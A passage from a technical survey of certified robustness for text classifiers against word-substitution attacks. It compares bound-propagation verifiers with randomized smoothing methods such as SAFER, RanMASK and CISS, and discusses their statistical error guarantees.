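Linear relaxation certifies a radius more than a thousand times larger than IBP's at one layer and more than a hundred million times larger at three. But its radius also shrinks with depth. On Yelp, it falls from about half the distance to the nearest harmful word to about 7% of it. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap between the radius and that distance, since the ball contains many points that are not words, and some of them may change the prediction.

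An attack on one word can be checked exactly without a verifier by trying every word in the vocabulary, which is how Shi and colleagues filled the last column. They used their verifier for attacks on up to two words, in sentences of at most 16 words. With two words changed, the average certified radius for the three-layer Yelp model was 0.035.

#### Choosing better planes

Each product also has a second upper plane, l_k q + u_q k − u_q l_k. In the example, it gives 5 − 2x, whose maximum is again 7. But any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also valid, and averaging 5 + 2x and 5 − 2x equally gives 5. The range is now 3 to 5, close to the true range of 3 to 4.

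*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this choice of planes throughout the network. Its fast method picks one of the two planes for each product by a simple rule. Its slower method takes a weighted average of the two planes for each product and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the certificate succeeds. On six-layer models, the slower method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues' method, and the fast one up to 1.8 times as large. The methods differed little on one-layer models, where fewer errors build up.

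The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certified radius for an SST sentence, using two GPUs.

| Model | Shi and colleagues' planes | Planes chosen by rule | Optimised planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The models had a width of 512, except for TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with a width of 312. All of them used layer normalisation without the variance. TinyBERT was 80.9% accurate on SST, slightly below the plain transformers, so its result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a strong pre-trained classifier.

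The attack could again move one word's vector anywhere within a ball around it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. A larger certified radius therefore shows that the bounds are tighter, but it protects against word substitution only if the ball contains the substitutes' vectors.

### Linear bounds for lists of words

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) removed the need to derive linear bounds by hand for each type of network. Its software, auto_LiRPA, breaks a network into elementary operations and applies a bounding rule to each, much as machine learning libraries do to compute gradients. The resulting bounds are differentiable, so they can replace interval bounds in the worst-case loss of certified training.

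The software can also work with substitution sets instead of balls. After all the substitutions, the lower bound on the correct class's lead has the form

a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ + … + a_n·x_n + c

where x_t is the vector of word t and a_t is a list of coefficients. Each word contributes a separate term. For an all-words attack, the verifier can therefore choose the substitute that makes each term smallest, without trying any combinations.

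Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming for fixed-budget attacks. The procedure goes through the text one word at a time and stores the lowest total so far for each number of replacements used. At each word, it compares keeping the original with using one replacement on the most harmful substitute. With a budget of three, it updates only four totals per word.

This addresses a weakness of IBP. Huang and colleagues' simplex also accounts for the number of replacements, but only in the first layer; later layers use intervals. A linear bound keeps each word's contribution separate through to the output, where the verifier can apply the replacement budget and the real word vectors. The bound is still inexact because the planes and lines used inside the network over-approximate its nonlinear operations.

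Xu and colleagues' sentiment transformer had one layer, four attention heads and a width of 64. It was much smaller than the models Liu and colleagues later verified, but its guarantee covered something closer to a real word substitution attack.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of possible activations by a centre and a list of directions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes each point in the set as the centre plus a multiple of each direction, with every multiplier between −1 and 1. Activations that share a direction depend on the same multiplier, so the zonotope preserves part of the relationship between them.

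The query and key in the example already have this form. Both have a centre of 2, and x moves them in opposite directions. An affine layer transforms the centre and the directions exactly. The product, 4 − x², is harder because a zonotope cannot represent the squared term. A simple rule replaces −x² with a new independent quantity between −1 and 1, which gives a range of 3 to 5. A more careful rule takes into account that x² is never negative and gives the exact range of 3 to 4.

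Every such replacement adds a direction, so zonotopes take more computation to propagate as the network gets deeper. Bonaert and colleagues' DeepT (2021), the first zonotope verifier for transformers, reduces the number of directions to save time. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), it also constrains the sum of the softmax weights, which intervals allow to exceed 1. DeepT made it possible to verify longer sentences in which every word can change, whereas Shi and colleagues had allowed at most two words to change.

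Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, applied zonotopes to deeper transformers. They first trained word vectors that put interchangeable words very close together, then froze the vectors and trained a transformer on top. For each sentence, they let every word vector move at once and searched for the largest movement that provably left the prediction unchanged. If that movement was at least as large as the largest distance between interchangeable words, no combination of substitutions could change the prediction.

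The first task was to predict from a census record, written as a sentence, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The interchangeable words were the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", all within 0.0003 of the original in every coordinate. A transformer with eight blocks, or layers, was certified on 90% of 50 sentences and one with ten blocks on 12%, although both were 88% accurate. A three-block model for detecting toxic comments was 95% accurate and was certified on 50% of its sentences.

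Chen and colleagues counted every sentence whose prediction could not change, including those that the model classified wrongly, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. The fall from 90% to 12% may mean that the ten-block model is sensitive to gendered words, or it may mean that the bounds became too loose. Chen and colleagues could not determine which.

The results also depend heavily on the word vectors. Merging gendered words is reasonable in a model that should ignore gender, but merging synonyms could erase distinctions that a sentiment classifier needs. In the toxicity model, the neighbours included word fragments as well as equivalent insults, so neighbours were not always interchangeable.

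### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose to prove the result, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the range of an uncertain quantity and bounds each part separately. In the example, splitting x at 0 gives one half in which q lies between 2 and 3 and k between 1 and 2. The first upper plane becomes 2q + 2k − 4, which equals 4. In the other half, the second plane gives the same result. The verifier now has the exact range of 3 to 4, but it had to calculate two sets of bounds. Each further split can double the work, and a transformer has many uncertain quantities to split.

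Most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers relied on ReLU, which has an obvious splitting point at zero. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to other operations in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, with a framework called GenBaB. It calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. It chooses which quantity to split next by using the linear bounds to quickly estimate how much each split would help. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's international competition in 2023 and 2024.

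The extra precision takes much more computing time. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared verifiers on small attention models for images. Ordinary linear relaxation took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per trial, linear relaxation with optimised slopes took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch-and-bound took 268 to 395 seconds. These times come from a few selected experiments with a limit of 600 seconds per input, so they indicate the order of magnitude rather than the running time for a text classifier.

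*Are Transformers More Robust?* computes the exact smallest change that alters a transformer's prediction. It does this with a mixed-integer solver, for models that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. Liu and colleagues note that this method scales less well than approximate bounds. It also does not apply directly to BERT or other models with ordinary softmax attention.

### How large a model can be

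The deepest language model with deterministic certificates against word substitution appears to be Chen and colleagues' ten-block transformer. Their method certified only 12% of sentences for that model, so the eight-block version better indicates what the method can handle. Both were custom models, and only their word vectors were pre-trained. The standard base version of BERT has 12 layers of width 768, and Chen and colleagues excluded it because they considered verification intractable. Shi and colleagues had given a similar reason for leaving BERT out in 2020.

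Ataei works with a pre-trained model, GPT-2 small, but certifies one attention head at a time. The method treats the head as a single optimisation problem, which preserves the dependence between its attention weights and value vectors. With the query fixed, its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of linear relaxation.

When the query could vary too, the median time per head rose from 22 seconds with five tokens (words or parts of words) to 382 seconds with thirteen. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so bounding all of them at one position in a thirteen-token text would take about 15 hours. A guarantee for the whole model would also require combining these bounds. The perturbations were also very small. The bounds were most accurate when the vectors that a head reads moved by less than about 0.4% of their length, and the vectors for ordinary synonyms are probably much further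 apart.

#### What theory rules out

Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the query and a key can both vary within boxes, even for a text of two words. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an upper bound that is off by at most 1/200 of the output's full range when the score between the two words can vary by a moderate amount, so any fast verifier that starts from boxes must be loose for some attention heads.

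However, the attacker in a word substitution attack chooses from lists, and Ataei shows that this makes a single head much easier to verify. Let s_j be the score of word j and h_j the number that the head reads from it. The output is the sum of exp(s_j) h_j divided by the sum of exp(s_j). It exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0

Once the query is fixed, each term in this sum depends on only one word, so the verifier can pick the substitute that makes each term largest. It then repeats the calculation for every possible query word and adjusts λ until it finds the maximum. A 20-word text with five choices for each word has about 10^14 variants, but the verifier needs fewer than 500 scores.

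This shortcut works only where a head's inputs are the words themselves, as in the first layer. In later layers, the representation at each position depends on the whole text, so it no longer has a short list of possible values, and the positions no longer vary independently. Verifiers then have to use boxes, linear bounds or zonotopes. Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, as Shi and colleagues note.

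These theorems rule out a fast method that is exact for every network, but they allow useful certificates for particular models, especially models trained to be easy to verify. No theorem prevents a deterministic certificate against word substitution for a full-sized pre-trained model such as BERT, but nobody appears to have produced one yet.

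## How randomized smoothing certifies a text classifier

Randomized smoothing has produced certificates for BERT since 2020 because it does not need bounds on the operations inside the network. A class's vote share is the share of randomly altered copies of the input text that the base classifier assigns to that class. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest vote share.

If an attacker changes some words in a text, the method's randomly altered copies follow a different distribution. But the old and new distributions overlap, and the base classifier gives the same answer to any copy that both texts could produce. The vote shares can therefore change only as much as the distributions differ. This difference depends on how the method alters texts and what the attacker may do, not on the base classifier.

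### Replacing words at random

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, makes each copy by independently replacing every word with a random member of that word's smoothing set. Every member, including the original word, is equally likely.

SAFER builds the smoothing sets from the attacker's substitution sets. It links each word to its substitutes, those words to their own substitutes, and so on. All the words linked this way form a synonym group. If the group has at most K words, each member's smoothing set is the whole group. If the group is larger, a word's smoothing set is the K members whose vectors are most similar to its own. Ye and colleagues normally set K to 100.

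For each word, SAFER then finds the substitute whose smoothing set has the least in common with the word's own. The fraction of the smoothing set that the two share is the word's worst-case overlap. The largest share of probability that an attacker can move is

q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R),

where o₁ to o_R are the overlaps of the R words with the smallest overlaps, and R is the number of words the attacker may replace. For an all-words attack, the product runs over the whole text.

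The overlaps multiply because the draws are independent. A copy could have come from both texts only if every replaced word drew something from the shared part of its smoothing sets. Substitutes belong to the same synonym group, so their smoothing sets have equal size, and each shared copy is equally likely under both texts. The attack thus leaves a share 1 − q of the votes untouched. In the worst case, the top class loses q and the runner-up gains q, so SAFER certifies the text if

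top vote share − runner-up's vote share > 2q.

Suppose the text is "good film", K is 5, and the attacker may replace "good" with "great" or "fine".

| Word | Smoothing set | Overlap with the set for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | good, great, fine, nice, lovely | – |
| great | great, good, fine, nice, superb | 4/5 |
| fine | fine, good, nice, okay, decent | 3/5 |

The worst-case overlap for "good" is 3/5. If the synonym group of "film" is "film", "movie" and "picture", it fits within K, so all three words have the same smoothing set and an overlap of 1. This gives q = 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, so the top class needs a lead of more than 0.8.

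The text has 15 equally likely copies. If the attacker changes it to "fine film", the six copies with "great" or "lovely" can no longer occur, and six new ones with "okay" or "decent" replace them. If the base classifier labels 14 of the original 15 copies positive, at least eight of the 15 copies after the attack are positive, so the prediction does not change. The lead, which is the positive share minus the negative share, is 13/15, or 0.87, and SAFER issues a certificate. With 13 positive copies, the lead is only 0.73, and SAFER does not issue a certificate because the attack could leave only seven of the 15 copies positive.

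A real text has too many copies to enumerate, so Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 5,000 random copies and require a slightly larger lead to allow for sampling error. They also train the base classifier on randomly altered texts, because it must classify such texts well for the vote to be clear.

### Why the vote shares allow no better bound

SAFER's rule uses only the vote shares, so it has to allow for a base classifier that calls all six lost copies positive and all six new ones negative. The case with 13 positive copies looks safer than the rule implies, since a sentiment classifier would probably call "decent film" positive. But Ye and colleagues prove that, for any vote shares of the top two classes, there is a classifier whose top class loses the full q, or all its votes if it has fewer, and whose runner-up gains as much as the bound allows. Any more generous rule based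 on the same vote shares would therefore be wrong for some classifier.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this worst-case calculation as a knapsack problem. An adversary must distribute a fixed amount of correct votes among the possible copies so that as few as possible survive the attack. The adversary does best by first placing correct votes on copies that the attack makes impossible to generate. In SAFER, every copy of the original text either becomes impossible or keeps its full probability, so the calculation reduces to subtracting q.

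A tighter certificate would need more information about the base classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues show that the bound can improve if each copy must receive a whole vote rather than a fraction of one. But calculating the bound exactly then requires handling each copy individually, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### How long reviews can still qualify

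A lead cannot exceed 1, so q must stay below 0.5. With two classes, the top class's vote share must exceed 0.5 + q. This condition is very hard to meet when many words have imperfect overlaps. If each replaceable word has an overlap of 0.99, then q = 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n words, which stays below 0.5 only up to n = 68. At 68 words, the top class needs more than 99.5% of the votes. The limit falls to 13 words at an overlap of 0.95 and to 6 at 0.9.

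IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, and Ye and colleagues allow the attacker to replace all of them. Certification is still possible because many words do not reduce the product of overlaps. A word without substitutes has an overlap of 1. So does a word whose whole synonym group fits in the smoothing set, because every member then produces the same random replacements with the same probabilities. Replacing "film" with "movie" in the example therefore does not change the distribution of copies.

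If all the replaceable words in a review belong to such groups, q is 0 and any lead is enough, however long the review, because the smoothed classifier gives every variant the same vote shares. For these words, SAFER has the same effect as merging synonyms into one symbol, which Jia and colleagues had rejected because it joins "good" with "bad". SAFER avoids a complete merger by capping the smoothing set at K, so words in larger groups keep different smoothing sets, but each of those words can add to q.

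#### Choosing K

A larger K lets more synonym groups fit completely, which lowers q, but it also allows replacements further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off with a CNN on 1,250 IMDB test reviews. Clean accuracy here is that of the smoothed classifier.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
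| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Raising K from 20 to 100 added almost 16 points of certified accuracy and barely lowered clean accuracy. At K = 1,000, nearly every correct answer was certified, but there were far fewer correct answers. The certified accuracies at K = 100 and K = 250 are too close to tell from this sample which value is better.

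Large synonym groups may contain words of opposite sentiment, which would explain the loss at K = 1,000. Unrestricted replacement lowers accuracy even more. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports on a classifier that takes text and images together. Random replacement throughout the text at a rate of 10% lowered its smoothed accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and a rate of 25% lowered it to 32.4%. When the replacements affected only words appended to the text, accuracy at the 25% rate was 94.9%.

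### Masking words

SAFER's certificate depends on knowing the attacker's substitution sets. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) remove this requirement by hiding words instead of replacing them. Their method, RanMASK, keeps k randomly chosen words from a text of h words and puts a mask symbol in place of the others. BERT and similar models are suitable base classifiers because they are pre-trained largely by filling in masked words.

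The certificate is for a fixed-budget attack that may replace up to d words with anything, including misspellings. A masked copy that hides all the changed words is identical to a copy of the original text. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can receive a different vote. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a 40-word text with four words kept, five changed words affect 1 − 52,360/91,390 of the copies, or 42.7%. If the correct class's vote share minus Δ is still above 0.5, the attack cannot change the answer.

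Zeng and colleagues adapted this argument from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which applies it to images by hiding random pixels. Hiding pixels certified robustness to more changed pixels than a concurrent method that replaced them with random values. The median was 8 pixels compared with 4 on handwritten digits, and 16 compared with 1 on ImageNet photographs.

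Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that, at the same vote share and rate of alteration, replacing words with random ones from the whole vocabulary gives a bound at least as strong as masking does. The two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows. Masking's advantage must therefore come from higher vote shares, presumably because a blank misleads the base classifier less than a wrong word does.

The same arithmetic applies to masking and SAFER. If a method masks each word independently with probability 0.9, every word has an overlap of 0.9, and five changed words affect 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the copies. This is slightly below RanMASK's 42.7% because RanMASK keeps exactly four words each time. Both can certify at most six changed words, even if the vote is unanimous. Masking cannot certify against an attack that changes every word, because every copy that keeps any word then contains a changed one.

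Masking more words lowers Δ but gives the base classifier less text to use. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues could not train a useful classifier at a masking rate of 90%. They attribute this to the mask usually hiding the few words that carry a sentence's sentiment.

To cover insertions and deletions as well, *CERT-ED* deletes random words instead of masking them. For r edits of any kind, its condition is

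(deletion rate)^r ≥ 1 − (lead of the top class)/2.

At a deletion rate of 90%, the largest possible certificate is again six edits. The median certificate was six edits on two of the five datasets tested, so at least half the texts in those datasets reached the limit.

For large language models, Wang, Jin and colleagues combine masking with replacement in *CluCERT*, which masks random words and substitutes similar ones.

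### RanMASK's factor β

Zeng and colleagues do not subtract the full Δ. They point out that the correct class can lose only the votes it had among the affected copies. If β is the share of affected copies that the base classifier originally assigned to the correct class, its vote share p falls by at most βΔ. The condition for a certificate becomes

p − βΔ > 0.5.

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove this inequality in the preprint of the same title. But β depends on which words the attacker changes. A guarantee against every choice of five words must use the largest β among those choices, and a 40-word text has 658,008 of them.

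The procedure for estimating β instead takes an average over randomly chosen positions. Zeng and colleagues found that this average was almost identical to p on AG News and SST-2, so they set β equal to p in all their experiments.

The measurement was almost bound to give this result, because every masked copy keeps the same number of words and so has the same chance of containing at least one of d randomly placed changes. The average of β over all positions is therefore exactly p for any base classifier and any text. This average gives no information about β when an attacker chooses the positions.

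Suppose a 40-word review has five strongly positive words and the masking rate is 90%. The base classifier is right on every copy that keeps at least one of the five, which is 42.7% of all copies, and on enough of the remaining copies to bring p to 90%. For these five words, β is 1. If the attacker finds replacements that turn all the affected copies negative, the positive vote share falls to 47.3% and the answer changes. But with β set to p, RanMASK calculates 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.427 = 0.516 and certifies the review against five changes.

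The guarantee therefore no longer holds when β is estimated. Setting β = 1 is safe and gives Levine and Feizi's original rule. Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that, for independent masking, this rule is the best possible when only the vote share is known, so a lower β requires more information about the base classifier.

The following table shows how much the choice matters for a 40-word text with four words kept, ignoring sampling error.

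| Changed words | Affected copies | Vote share needed with β = 1 | Vote share needed with β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

For five changed words, certificates lack a valid basis when the text's vote share is between 87.3% and 92.7%. Some or even most of these texts may be robust, since a real classifier will often give the right answer to a copy that contains a changed word, but the procedure does not prove that they are.

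#### An extra word in the count

The published algorithm also appears to overstate the number of word substitutions it certifies by one. It raises d step by step until the condition fails, then returns the failing value instead of the last one that passed.

The reported results fit this reading. At a masking rate of 40%, each word stays visible in about 60% of the copies. Even a unanimous vote would leave only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the vote after one changed word, so no text should receive a certificate, but Zeng and colleagues report a median of one certified word on AG News at this rate. *CERT-ED* repeated the AG News experiment at a masking rate of 80% and found a median of two words, compared with three in the original.

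Later work such as *MaskPure* (2024) also estimates β as p. *MaskPure* reports a median of one certified word at a masking rate of 10%, where each word remains visible in about 90% of the copies. Vote shares alone cannot support that certificate. RanMASK's vote shares remain valid, so correcting it only requires setting β to 1 and returning the last d that passes. Without this correction, the published medians are not reliable guarantees.

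### Adding noise inside the network

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) combine smoothing with IBP in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. Their method, CISS, uses a shallow convolutional encoder to convert the text into a vector and IBP to bound how far an attacker can move that vector. Smoothing with random noise then certifies the deep layers above the encoder, where interval bounds would be too loose.

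For a text with encoder output s, IBP gives each coordinate a lower limit l_j and an upper limit u_j over all allowed substitutions. No substitution can move the vector further than the distance to the most remote corner of this box:

D = √(Σ max(u_j − s_j, s_j − l_j)²), summing over all coordinates j.

CISS then makes many noisy copies of s by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and classifies each copy. The classifier uses BERT, which normally takes words as input, so each noisy vector first passes through a small convolutional decoder. The smoothed classifier again returns the class with the most votes.

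The certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who developed it for images. Shifting the centre of a Gaussian cloud by a distance D leaves much of the cloud where it was. If the top class has vote share p before the shift, it has at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

afterwards. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result stays above one half as long as D is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 1, a vote share of 90% covers a distance of 1.28, 99% covers 2.33, and 99.9% covers 3.09.

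The small network from the IBP example can serve as an encoder if it stops after the ReLU. It maps "good" to (1, 0), and IBP allows both coordinates to range from 0 to 2. The farthest corners are (0, 2) and (2, 2), both at distance D = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. With σ = 1, the correct class needs 98.7% of the votes. The farthest real substitute, "great", maps to (1, 2), which is at distance 2 and would require only 97.7%. The looseness of IBP therefore raises the required vote share by one percentage point here. It does not compound through BERT because CISS does not propagate intervals through that part of the model.

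CISS trains the encoder and the deep layers together. Besides the usual classification loss, it adds a penalty, weighted by γ, for every text for which D is larger than the certified distance minus a margin m. Training can lower this penalty by moving the encoder outputs of substitutes closer together or by making the base classifier more consistent under noise. On IMDB, certified accuracy was 48.1% with γ = 0.25 and 75.3% with γ = 4, in a test with fewer noise samples than the main experiments.

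The noise level σ hardly affected certified accuracy, which stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% on Yelp reviews as σ rose from 0.5 to 4. The encoder can compensate for more noise by producing larger vectors, because the certificate depends only on the ratio of distance to noise.

CISS therefore has no equivalent of SAFER's choice of K. Zhao and colleagues argue that SAFER's smoothing sets connect many unrelated words and so make texts harder to classify. In their comparison, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the smoothing to gain robustness. They interpret the noise in CISS causally, as a way to stop the classifier from relying on features that an attacker can manipulate, such as style, but the certificate does not depend on this interpretation.

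SAFER can use any existing classifier as its base, including models that read characters or parts of words. CISS requires a specific model structure, with an encoder simple enough for IBP and a decoder that connects it to BERT. It also requires training the whole system jointly against a known list of substitutes.

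## Sample counts, error probability and abstention

SAFER, RanMASK and CISS certify a text when its vote shares pass a threshold, but most texts have too many possible copies to compute the exact shares. For a 229-word review with 23 words left visible, RanMASK has more than 10^31 possible masked copies. Some short texts have few enough copies to classify them all. The 40-word text in the earlier examples has only 91,390 copies with four words visible, so its certificate could be computed without sampling error.

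The methods estimate the vote shares from a random sample of copies. An estimate can be too high by chance, and a text whose true share is below the threshold can then receive a false certificate. To make this rare, the methods replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share in at most a stated fraction of runs, such as 1%. A text with a false certificate may still be robust, because the thresholds are set for the worst possible base classifier.

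### SAFER's test

Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent votes is far from its true value. With n sampled copies, the probability that a class's observed vote share exceeds its true share by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). The same bound applies to the probability that the observed share falls below the true share by ε or more.

The observed lead is too large if the correct class's share is too high or a rival's share is too low, so the test allows for one such error per class. With C classes and a total error probability δ, Ye and colleagues set C × exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε. The lead is the difference between two estimates, each of which may be off by ε, so they subtract 2ε from it. SAFER then certifies a text if

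observed lead > 2q + 2√((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / (2n)).

Ye and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and n to 5,000 in all their experiments. The table shows the effect of other sample sizes when there are two classes. The last column gives the largest number of replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.99, for which a unanimous vote could certify the prediction.

| Samples | Extra lead required | Largest q with a unanimous vote | Words covered |
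|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 0.45 | 59 |
| 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.48 | 64 |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.50 | 68 |

In the "good film" example, the lead was 0.87 against a threshold of 0.8. With 5,000 samples the threshold rises to 0.846, and the text would nearly always pass. With 1,000 samples it rises to 0.903, and the text would fail about 99 times in 100 even though it meets the true condition. With 100 samples it would be 1.13, which no lead can reach. The number of classes matters much less: for the four classes of AG News, the extra lead required at 5,000 samples is 0.049, compared with 0.046 in this example.

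The test checks the lead of the correct class, which Ye and colleagues know from the labels on their test reviews. This works for measuring certified accuracy, because a text the smoothed classifier gets wrong fails automatically. A deployed system has no labels, so it must use the votes to choose which class to certify.

### Two batches of votes

Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use a small batch of copies to identify the leading class and a much larger batch to certify it. The procedure counts that class's votes in the second batch and calculates a lower bound on its true vote share. It then assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. For images, they used 100 copies in the first batch and 100,000 in the second. Zhao and colleagues adapted the procedure for CISS, with batches of 50 and 30,000.

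The lower bound comes from the exact binomial distribution of the vote count. If the class receives k of n votes, the bound is the true vote share at which a count of k or more would have probability α, the chosen error probability. If the true share were lower, a count that high would be less likely than α.

This calculation is valid only for a class chosen before the count. Suppose the base classifier splits its votes evenly between two classes, so that neither should receive a certificate. If the procedure chose one of them beforehand, the bound for that class exceeds one half by chance with probability at most α. If the procedure instead picks the class with more votes and calculates the bound from the same votes, either class can receive a false certificate, and the probability can reach 2α. Choosing the class from one batch of votes and calculating the bound from a second keeps the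 probability at most α. If the first batch leads to the wrong choice, the text usually receives no certificate, because the chosen class then gets less than half of the second batch.

A larger allowance for error can replace the separate batch. SAFER's two-class margin already covers an error in either direction, so the test would remain valid if it certified whichever class was leading.

#### When every vote agrees

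If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), where α is the error probability, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify a share of 100%. With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933 for 100 votes, 0.9931 for 1,000, and 0.99977 for the 30,000 that CISS uses.

This ceiling can determine whether a text receives a certificate. With four of 40 words visible, a masking certificate against six changed words requires a vote share above 99.26% when β is 1. If all 1,000 votes agree, the lower bound is just high enough. If one vote differs, the bound falls to 99.1% and the text can't be certified against six changes.

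For CISS, the ceiling limits the distance a certificate can cover. With 30,000 unanimous votes and an error probability of 0.001, a certificate covers 3.5 times the noise level σ. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 votes. CISS can partly avoid this problem because its training also shortens the distance a certificate has to cover.

The exact bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when the votes nearly all agree. For 5,000 unanimous votes at an error probability of 1%, it gives a true vote share of at least 99.91%, which with two classes is a lead of at least 0.998. SAFER's test subtracts 0.046 from the observed lead of 1. The advantage is smaller for closer votes, and at an observed share of 75% the exact bound would subtract about 0.03 from the lead.

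### Abstaining and declining to certify

Returning a class is easier than certifying it, and Cohen and colleagues have a separate procedure for prediction. It compares the vote counts of the top two classes and abstains if an even split between them could plausibly have produced the difference. The probability that it returns a class other than the ideal smoothed classifier's is at most α. With 100 votes, two classes and α = 0.001, the procedure returns a class at 67 votes to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34.

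In their experiments on ImageNet photographs, abstentions became rare as the number of votes grew.

| Votes per image | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong, so increasing the number of votes to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers by only four percentage points.

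A text can receive a prediction without a certificate when the top class is clear but its vote share is too low to rule out an attack. CISS has separate rules for abstaining from a prediction and declining to certify. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify. If the two batches have different top classes, it keeps the prediction and reports a certificate for zero edits.

An abstention from prediction counts as a failure for both clean and certified accuracy, because the system returns no class. If the system returns the correct class without a certificate, the text counts towards clean accuracy but not certified accuracy. Either outcome may disappear with a larger sample if the text was close to the threshold.

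### False certificates across a test set

The error probability applies to each text separately, so false certificates can accumulate over a test set. Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 IMDB reviews with an error probability of 1%, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 12.5. The table gives the equivalent limits for three methods.

| Method | Copies to choose the class | Copies for the bound | Error per text | Expected false certificates per 1,000 texts, at most |
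|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | None (uses the label) | 5,000 | 1% | 10 |
| CISS | 50 | 30,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 50 |

These limits assume that every text fails the condition, and only texts that fail it can receive a false certificate. SAFER's convolutional network had a certified accuracy of about 81% at K = 100, so about 235 of the 1,250 reviews received no certificate. If these are roughly the reviews that fail the condition, the expected number of false certificates is at most about 2.4. It is probably lower, since a text far below the threshold has much less than a 1% chance of passing.

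Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for a whole test set. Let A be the share of m texts that the procedure classified correctly and certified. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the share that the ideal smoothed classifier gets right and that is truly robust is at least

(A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)) / (1 − α).

With ρ = 0.001, this correction lowers SAFER's figure from 81.2% to 79.7%. The choice of test reviews adds more uncertainty, about two points in either direction for a sample of 1,250. On ImageNet, with an error probability of 0.1%, Cohen and colleagues found the corrected and uncorrected figures almost identical, and they report the uncorrected ones.

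The correction matters more when researchers save samples by accepting a higher error probability. Zhao and colleagues compared their main setting for CISS with one that used 300 copies for the bound and an error probability of 5%. Certified accuracy on IMDB fell from 76.45% to 75.25%, and they describe the results as similar. But if both runs covered all 25,000 test reviews, the correction lowers the accuracy they establish to 76.3% for the main setting and 73.4% for the 300-copy setting, which widens the gap from 1.2 points to 2.9.

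The stated error probability applies only to a single run. A text that just misses the condition may have nearly a 1% chance of receiving a false certificate in each run. If someone repeats the test 100 times with new random copies and keeps any certificate that appears, the chance rises to as much as 63%.

### Reducing the error probability

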